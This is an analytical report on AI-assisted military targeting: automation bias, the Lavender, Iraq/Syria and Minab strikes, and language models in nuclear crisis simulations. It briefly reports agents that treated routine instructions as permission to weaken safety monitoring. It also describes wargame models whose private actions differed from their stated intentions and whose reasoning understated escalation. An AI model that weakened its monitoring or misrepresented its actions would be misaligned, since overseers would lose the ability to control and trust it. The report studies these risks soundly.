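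A sample of 81 could easily miss a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longer report on the project, limits the conclusion to simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see for themselves.

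This limit matters a great deal for integrated systems, because an officer approving a strike on a truck may see only what the software shows, whereas the Australian trainees could see the rifle and the West Point cadets could see the wings. The experiments give good reason to doubt that people defer to AI automatically. They are much weaker evidence about people who have no other information, or who have approved the machine's targets every day for six months. Journalists have reported reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza, which would suggest a good deal of deference.

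Even the cadet experiment, which tested whether people followed bad advice, did not test whether they overlooked something the machine had missed. In targeting, for example, the software might fail to detect a family in the house next to the target, and the reviewers might not think to look for one.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

In two accidents involving automated air defences, people failed in different ways. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had been fighting Iranian patrol boats when its Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, picked up the airliner. The plane was climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew misread the system's data and concluded that the plane was descending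 towards them at the speed of a fighter. The captain ordered two missiles fired.

The official inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The mistakes also appeared in the first official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, that account had the plane diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, but Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing.

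Writers disagree about whether Aegis identified the plane correctly. Kahn and colleagues treat the accident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that Aegis misidentified the plane, but adds that investigators found the system had worked as designed and that operators misread ambiguous signals. Newspaper accounts of the inquiry support a narrower claim, that the computer had usable data on the plane's height and speed and the crew misinterpreted it. It is unclear whether anyone consciously distrusted the machine. The crew may have seen what they expected to see during a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that part of the defence secretary's response was to promise changes to the displays, which suggests that he did not attribute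 the problem to the crew alone.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the failure was much closer to automation bias. US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. A general troubled by what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation" asked the US Army Research Laboratory to investigate the human causes, as Hawley (2007) describes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

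Operational tests had shown for years that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the developers didn't fully fix the problem and the crews' training didn't cover it. Hawley describes a culture that emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), another cause was that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

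Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they mostly did what the Army had taught them. The automation had also grown gradually over 25 years, so the crews had gone from running a weapon to supervising one, but their training had not changed to match.

The Patriot error rate depends heavily on what one counts. US batteries fired at 11 objects, two of which were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and that Patriot radars may have observed them millions of times. If there were four million observations, two shootdowns would mean one fatal error in two million. A test could easily miss a fault that rare, but it killed three people in a month. An AI system that scans every vehicle in a country for army trucks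 would have the same problem, since it must not attack nearly all of the vehicles it scans.

The Board also found faults that operators could not have corrected. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be nearly cut off from other air defences. For the battery itself, the Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews quoted a spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, as saying that the Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. Even if this is right, the design relied on operators who trusted the software, in a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

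### When the machine is right

People make plenty of errors without AI, and it would be unfair to judge automated systems only by their failures. In 2003 the Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. People also misidentified a target in that war, when an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. On the Vincennes, a simple alert that the approaching aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives.

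AI could help reviewers in much the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that combines data from several sources to show whether civilians are in or near a building proposed as a target. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that during the 2015 campaign against Islamic State, planners said it could take over 45 days to get a target approved, because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Software that finds civilians quickly could protect them and shorten the wait. However, this was a company's demonstration at a trade show, which is not evidence that the software finds most civilians.

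Software that checks targets alongside a human could catch many of the errors the human misses. If each missed 30 per cent of wrong targets and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 9 per cent. Their mistakes are more likely to be unrelated than those of two tired officers at the same screen, provided that the software doesn't use the data and model that nominated the target. Software that can only object to targets is also much safer than software that nominates them, because if it wrongly reports a family in an empty house, the military loses time and perhaps a target.

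Such alerts help only if people act on them. In the Australian films, correct labels didn't significantly improve the trainees' decisions, although the trainees chose wrongly much more often when the stranger in one set of films carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Horowitz and Kahn found more promising results among people who did badly in practice. Among those who changed their answers when the AI could have either corrected or misled them, people who knew a lot about AI changed for the better nearly 70 per cent of the time. People who knew little did so only about half the time, which is about what they would have achieved by accepting advice blindly.

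### What might improve review

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. All three contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, so training reviewers would probably not be enough. Most proposed remedies also have much less evidence behind them than their advocates imply.

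**Training.** The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training helps, but Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended simulations with "unbriefed surprises", confusing events that crews don't know about in advance. That seems sensible for crews who had learned only routines, but Hawley does not report a test of whether it reduced errors. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge of AI could make people rely on it more. Their experiment did not train anybody, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason for armies to test officers before and after a short course instead of assuming that any course will help.

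To convey uncertainty, a system could show reviewers a range of possible identifications or a confidence score instead of a single label. The closest evidence concerns explanations. In the Israeli experiments, more information removed the reluctance to accept AI recommendations, and the researchers also report more thoughtful evaluation. However, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Explanations that lead reviewers to approve more strikes are an improvement only if the additional strikes are correct.

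Kreps proposes common thresholds for confidence scores across the armed services and their allies, under which high-confidence identifications could allow immediate action, medium ones would need human review, and low ones would require more intelligence. This would at least make units consistent, but errors with high scores would escape review. If 700 of 1,000 nominations score as high-confidence and 2 per cent of those are wrong, 14 wrongful strikes could go ahead without review. Before using such thresholds, a military would need to know that identifications with a score of 98 per cent are correct 98 per cent of the time in the place where it is fighting.

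A reviewer could watch the video and write down what the vehicle seems to be before the software's label appears. This should make the reviewer's judgment more independent of the label, and the review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output for themselves. In the aircraft experiments, all participants answered before receiving advice, so the results can't show whether this order helped. Researchers could easily test this by showing half the participants the AI's answer first. The method takes time, and it doesn't work if the officer can see only what the software has already selected.

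**Planted test errors.** A military could add deliberately wrong targets to the queue and record how many its reviewers reject, much as airport security adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. This would measure the share of errors that reviewers miss, and it might also keep them alert, because they would know that some of the targets are wrong. A precise estimate requires a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers miss 6 of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent. If they miss 60 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 24 to 37 per cent.

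Kreps suggests a related exercise in which several units receive identical data and commanders compare their responses. This would expose inconsistent practice but could miss mistakes that all the units make, so it would work better if the data contained errors the organisers already knew about. Planting errors is riskier in a live system than in a classroom. A fake truck on a shared map could mislead other users or even lead to a missile strike, so the system would have to show test targets only to the reviewer and block them automatically before an order goes out.

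**Limits on pace.** A commander who wants 30 minutes of review for each target, and has 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day, can have at most 480 targets reviewed a day without adding reviewers. Time pressure probably makes people rely more on advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by roughly three or four percentage points. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. A minimum review time also doesn't ensure that officers use it to check the target, and half an hour may achieve little if the screen shows them little useful information.

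Testing reviewers with planted errors could show how a faster pace affects the share they miss. Suppose a tenth of all nominations are wrong, and reviewers miss 10 per cent of these errors when they have 30 minutes per target and 40 per cent when they have ten. The slower pace would then lead to about 5 wrongful strikes a day from 480 nominations, and the faster one to about 58 from 1,440.

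## What AI-assisted strikes so far show

Experiments can only approximate what reviewers do in a war. Three cases give more direct evidence: Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza, the US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. In each campaign the military used AI and civilians died, but how much the AI contributed to the deaths is disputed or unknown.

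### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender became widely known in April 2024, when +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home, which the air force then often bombed.

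Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers told +972 that they mainly used that time to check that the target was a man. At 20 seconds per target, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

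They also said that the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and approved the system for wide use about two weeks into the war. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This estimate is rough: if the sample was 300 names, the result would be consistent with anything from about 2,500 to 5,000 errors. Checking that the target was a man would have caught almost none of the mistakes, which reportedly included police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

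The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Such a database could also produce scores, so the dispute about the technology may be partly over wording, but the military and the officers disagree in substance about the reviews. The officers spoke anonymously, but their accounts were detailed and unflattering to themselves. The military could answer them by publishing its sample check and the number of names its analysts rejected.

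In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, Israeli military personnel were warier of AI recommendations than of human ones. The hurried reviews in Gaza may therefore have been due more to orders and pace than to trust in AI.

Later findings have not established Lavender's real error rate. Human Rights Watch examined the Israeli military's digital tools without access to the systems, and warned in September 2024 that a suspicion score can't determine whether someone is a lawful target. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths by the date of those figures, so the named fighters made up about one in six of the dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures, and the database would have missed unidentified fighters.

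We could infer little about Lavender's accuracy even if we knew exactly what share of the dead were civilians. The officers told +972 that the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, which the military also denied. Suppose an army bombs the homes of 100 marked people, 10 of them wrongly marked, and each strike kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, made up of the 10 wrongly marked people and 500 bystanders. A model that made no errors would have spared 60 of them, the 10 wrongly marked people and the 50 bystanders killed with them. The other 450 would still have died, because people had decided to bomb homes and accept the deaths of bystanders.

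### Iraq and Syria, February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that month, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly linked AI to particular strikes. Moore's statement does not show which targets the software found or how analysts checked them.

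One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. In a review it released in summer 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian death from the strikes and said it had contacted the family. Airwars and The Independent identified al-Rawi as the victim in March 2026. His family had received a condolence letter dated January 2025 that did not describe the strike. They say the US military did not compensate them.

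It isn't clear whether the car was misidentified. If it belonged to a militia, the software may have worked well, and the failure was that nobody saw a student beside it in the dark, or that somebody saw him and accepted the risk. If the car was harmless, the mistake came earlier, in identifying it as a target, and the software could have made it.

A CENTCOM spokesperson first told Airwars that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". CENTCOM then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because an investigation will find no indication of AI if nobody recorded its use. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says none examined the technology used to select the target.

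### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two missiles, while Just Security describes three hitting the compound.

The death toll is also uncertain. Iranian officials initially reported at least 175 deaths (The New York Times, 2026), and in March the chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran cited more than 168 (UN News, 2026). The local prosecutor's final count, reported by Crust News in October, is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Early reports called the building a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

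The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Times found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The school had its own website. But data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop US targets, still labelled the building as military, and CENTCOM officers used that data to create the strike coordinates.

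At least one intelligence analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff then reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

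Commanders may also have had a more recent warning. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites CNN's earlier reporting that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

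### What the US investigation has found

Within a week of the strike, the military's initial damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside CENTCOM led a separate investigation and submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, even though the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years.

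In May, Admiral Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of its investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Bloomberg described the unreleased findings in September. Crust News and International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) relay an October report that Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. The findings do not appear to have been released by early December.

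The Pentagon's latest official statement on the inquiry seems to be from September, when a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the strike remained under investigation and declined to comment further. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". In September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that its failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

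### Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike

US officials told the Times in March that investigators had considered AI as a cause but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site, probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, and would have asked for an automated comparison of old and new images only if something had already seemed wrong.

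A mistake in 1999 supports this explanation. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, so this kind of failure can happen without AI.

Bloomberg's September account, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), gives AI a larger role. Officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Staff had used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some at CENTCOM reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since AI was only one of several causes.

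Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added functions to Maven for re-examining the intelligence behind a target and flagging inconsistencies. These additions suggest that such a check was feasible, though they are not an admission of fault.

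The March and September accounts are easier to reconcile than they appear from the headlines. There is no public evidence that a model labelled the school a naval building, although Craig Jones of Newcastle University, quoted by TRT World, said in March that nobody could rule this out. The September claim is that people relied on software for a check it wasn't making. This is a form of automation bias, which can occur even when the software works as designed.

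CNN reported that the software warned that intelligence was out of date and commanders went ahead anyway, while Bloomberg reported that staff expected a warning from Maven that never came. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in another system or covered Iranian targets in general, but at least one is wrong if the warnings appeared in Maven beside the Minab entry. All of this comes from anonymous officials, and publication of the full report could considerably change the current understanding of what happened.

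Some sources go well beyond the evidence. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Maven's "algorithmic recommendations contributed" to the attack. It bases this on the fact that the military used AI to speed up targeting in Iran, which doesn't show how this building became a target. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, more carefully calls AI's role unclear.

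Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence itself as a failure to take all feasible precautions, so the legal criticism doesn't depend on the answer.

### Attributing a wrong strike to AI

Even in a campaign that uses AI, AI may have played no part in a wrong strike. Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes, with AI nominating 600 of the targets and analysts nominating the other 400. If 3 per cent of the AI nominations and 5 per cent of the analysts' nominations are wrong, 18 wrong strikes come from AI and 20 from analysts. An investigator who knew only that a strike was wrong would put the chance that AI nominated the target at about 47 per cent.

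Even when AI nominated the target, it may not have caused the wrong strike. If analysts would have picked 6 of the 18 targets anyway because they used the same outdated database, AI nominations caused only 12 of the 38 wrong strikes. But AI may also have contributed to some of the other 20, if it raised the pace so much that nobody had time to check the analysts' own nominations. The Minab strike may be one that AI contributed to in this way.

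Human approval of a strike doesn't rule out the software as part of the cause either. The person who approved it could have stopped it, but may not have had any reason to.

To find out what the AI contributed, investigators need to know what would have happened without it, and a few records would help them a great deal.

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what first nominated the target, and which version of the model | Did AI propose this target at all? |
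| Source and date of the images and data behind the label | Would the same data have misled a person? |
| Warnings displayed, and who dismissed them | Did the software fail to warn, or did people ignore it? |
| What the reviewer saw, for how long, and what they changed | Could the review have caught the error? |
| One reference number for the nomination, order, strike and civilian-harm file | Can investigators connect a death to the other records? |

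With such records, investigators could rerun the decision. They would give a dozen analysts the original file with the AI's output removed, and another dozen the complete file. They would mix in other files so that no analyst knew which case had ended badly. If 10 of the first group rejected the target and only 3 of the second did, the AI's output probably mattered. If nearly everyone in both groups approved it, the error more likely came from the underlying data. The test would miss the effect of pace unless the analysts also worked under the original time limit.

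A reference number would have helped in al-Rawi's case, where CENTCOM couldn't match his death to the strikes Moore had described. Labelling AI-generated material is practical too. According to Airwars, the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that the agency uses AI so routinely that it has a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. That disclosure would be much more useful to investigators if it stayed attached to a target through to the strike record.

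Members of Congress have asked for some of this information about Minab. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target, according to Air Force Times. In July Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how analysts report concerns about a target and what review follows. Kaine's letter doesn't mention AI, but the answers to his questions may reveal more, since the 2019 warning was lost between two databases.

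### Whether precision has improved

Defenders of AI-assisted targeting argue that it makes strikes more precise. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which sometimes cause terrible accidents but, he writes, have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. He also argues that AI would probably have avoided the Minab mistake, because software can compare satellite images in fine detail and search public records, and even Iranian business listings included the school. This is a good argument for having software do those checks, but it doesn't show that precision has improved, since the US military had Maven and still hit the school.

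"Precision" can mean that a weapon hits where it was aimed or that it was aimed at the right target. The Tomahawks in Minab were precise only in the first sense. Most of the public accuracy figures concern the second sense, and they are low. Maven, already less accurate than human analysts in tests, reportedly fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. An experimental US Air Force targeting program did worse in 2021, with about 25 per cent accuracy despite rating its own confidence at 90 per cent. These figures are old, and newer models are surely better.

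The White House claimed in April that all of the more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran were legitimate military targets. News organisations had already documented destroyed civilian buildings, and the targets struck included the school in Minab.

Comparing the share of strikes that killed civilians before and after a military adopted AI can mislead if the mix of targets also changed. In the invented figures below, AI raises that share in both settings, yet the overall share falls by half because most of the new strikes are in the desert, where strikes kill civilians less often.

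| Setting | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 2 of 200 strikes killed civilians (1%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
| Cities | 80 of 800 (10%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| **All strikes** | **82 of 1,000 (8.2%)** | **200 of 5,000 (4%)** |

A fair comparison of strikes before and after militaries adopted AI would match them by place, type of target, weapon and time of day. It would also require equally thorough investigations of reported civilian deaths in both periods, and would include the total number of deaths as well as the rate. Few militaries could produce these figures. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, describes data on civilian harm as fragmented and neglected, while data on enemy forces gets enormous resources. The Pentagon has also cut most of the staff who worked on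 civilian harm.

Militaries could get better evidence without waiting for another war. They could collect old target files whose correct answers they now know, including files on buildings that changed from military to civilian use, and assign them at random to teams with and without AI. The teams would have the same amount of time, and the organisers would count the civilian sites each team approved and the military sites it rejected.

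CENTCOM could also run its February 2026 target list through Maven's new checks and have analysts verify every warning and a random sample of the entries without one. If the software flagged the school and a few dozen other sites, most of them correctly, Albergotti's argument would look much stronger. If it flagged half the list, officers in a hurry would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

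## General-purpose models bought from AI companies: their behaviour and who limits their use

Most of the software described so far does one job, such as finding vehicles in images or ranking nearby aircraft. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model from a commercial developer, can do many jobs without retraining. An officer who wants to close a supply road could ask one to summarise intelligence reports, draft a plan, rank ways of carrying it out, and write the orders. If the model works as an agent, it can also search databases, request new drone images, and fill in target files itself.

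US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence.

### Why these models are harder to check

Testers can measure an object detector by showing it ten thousand labelled images and counting its mistakes. A general-purpose model's summary of forty reports is harder to score because there is no single correct answer to compare it with. Two good analysts would write different summaries, and the worst error may be an omission, such as leaving out the one report in which a villager mentions water deliveries. An officer could catch that by reading all forty reports, but then the model would have saved no time.

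Language models can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives dangerous advice 1 per cent of the time, testers would have to ask about 300 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

An object detector draws a box around a truck and gives a confidence score, while a language model can write a page explaining why the truck should be classed as military, citing evidence such as the driver's contacts and a warehouse's history. The explanation may be just as well written when the conclusion is wrong, so it can increase misplaced trust.

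What testers and users learn about a model can quickly go out of date. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. If Hegseth gets the latest models within 30 days of their release, as he wants, officers may have to learn a new model's weaknesses several times a year.

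Agents can also accumulate errors over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98 per cent of the time, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes the whole task correctly only about 67 per cent of the time. In 2026, developers reported cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In two of these, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

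### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how models handle conflict by having them play national leaders. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now several generations old.

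*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and told only the side that had made the choice.

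In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
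| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both through the accident rule) |

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and lost all of those games to the other models, but when it faced a deadline it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne suspects that its training made it cautious only until defeat looked certain, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a safety test without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look much more restrained than it was.

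The models' explanations would be hard to review in a real crisis. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 per decision, and an officer would need about five minutes to read the reasoning for each one. The reasoning could also make an action sound more careful than it was. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule then turned them into all-out war.

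*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models but gave them no opponent. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalating a crisis, building nuclear weapons, stopping others from building them, and arms control. The researchers varied the country and the wording to turn these into 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

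In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of responses. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent of its responses. But the advice was unstable, which an officer who asked only once could not detect. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

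The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, because Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often.

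Nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of Payne's games but in under 2 per cent of answers in the other experiment, although GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, and an average game involved about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games. Payne's models faced an opponent who might strike first, and each game had a winner. Some models also had to play a risk-taking leader, or were told that their opportunity might not come again.

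Other experiments give further reason to doubt that models are simply aggressive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with human participants in four simulations of real crises. The models made similar choices to the humans in the opening rounds but diverged later, and their explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

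### From simulated leaders to real advice

The experiments give good reason not to trust a model's advice after a single test, since a deadline, a different country or chance can change it. They provide much less evidence about how that advice would affect a commander, because the models in these games made the decisions themselves, whereas a real commander could reject a reckless recommendation immediately. Subtler influence, which none of the games measured, may be more dangerous. For example, a model's summary could make an enemy's exercise look like preparation for an attack.

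*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly avoids claiming that models behave like human decision-makers or states. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether officers would have been more consistent. They also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested. The Pentagon uses special versions, including Claude Gov, which is for national security users. Newer models have also replaced the ones in Payne's games.

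A more direct test would give 40 teams of officers the same simulated crisis and let a randomly chosen half use the model that their command uses. Researchers could then compare how often each group escalated and which options it never discussed. If the teams with the model escalated more, or overlooked options that the model had left out, the case for keeping the model out of such decisions would be much stronger.

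### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

A supplier can try to reduce these risks by forbidding certain uses. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For a long time these limits caused little trouble. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

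In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

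In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the military can use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier can't impose stricter limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through their suppliers. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

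Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including any unrelated to defence. The US campaign against Iran began the following day.

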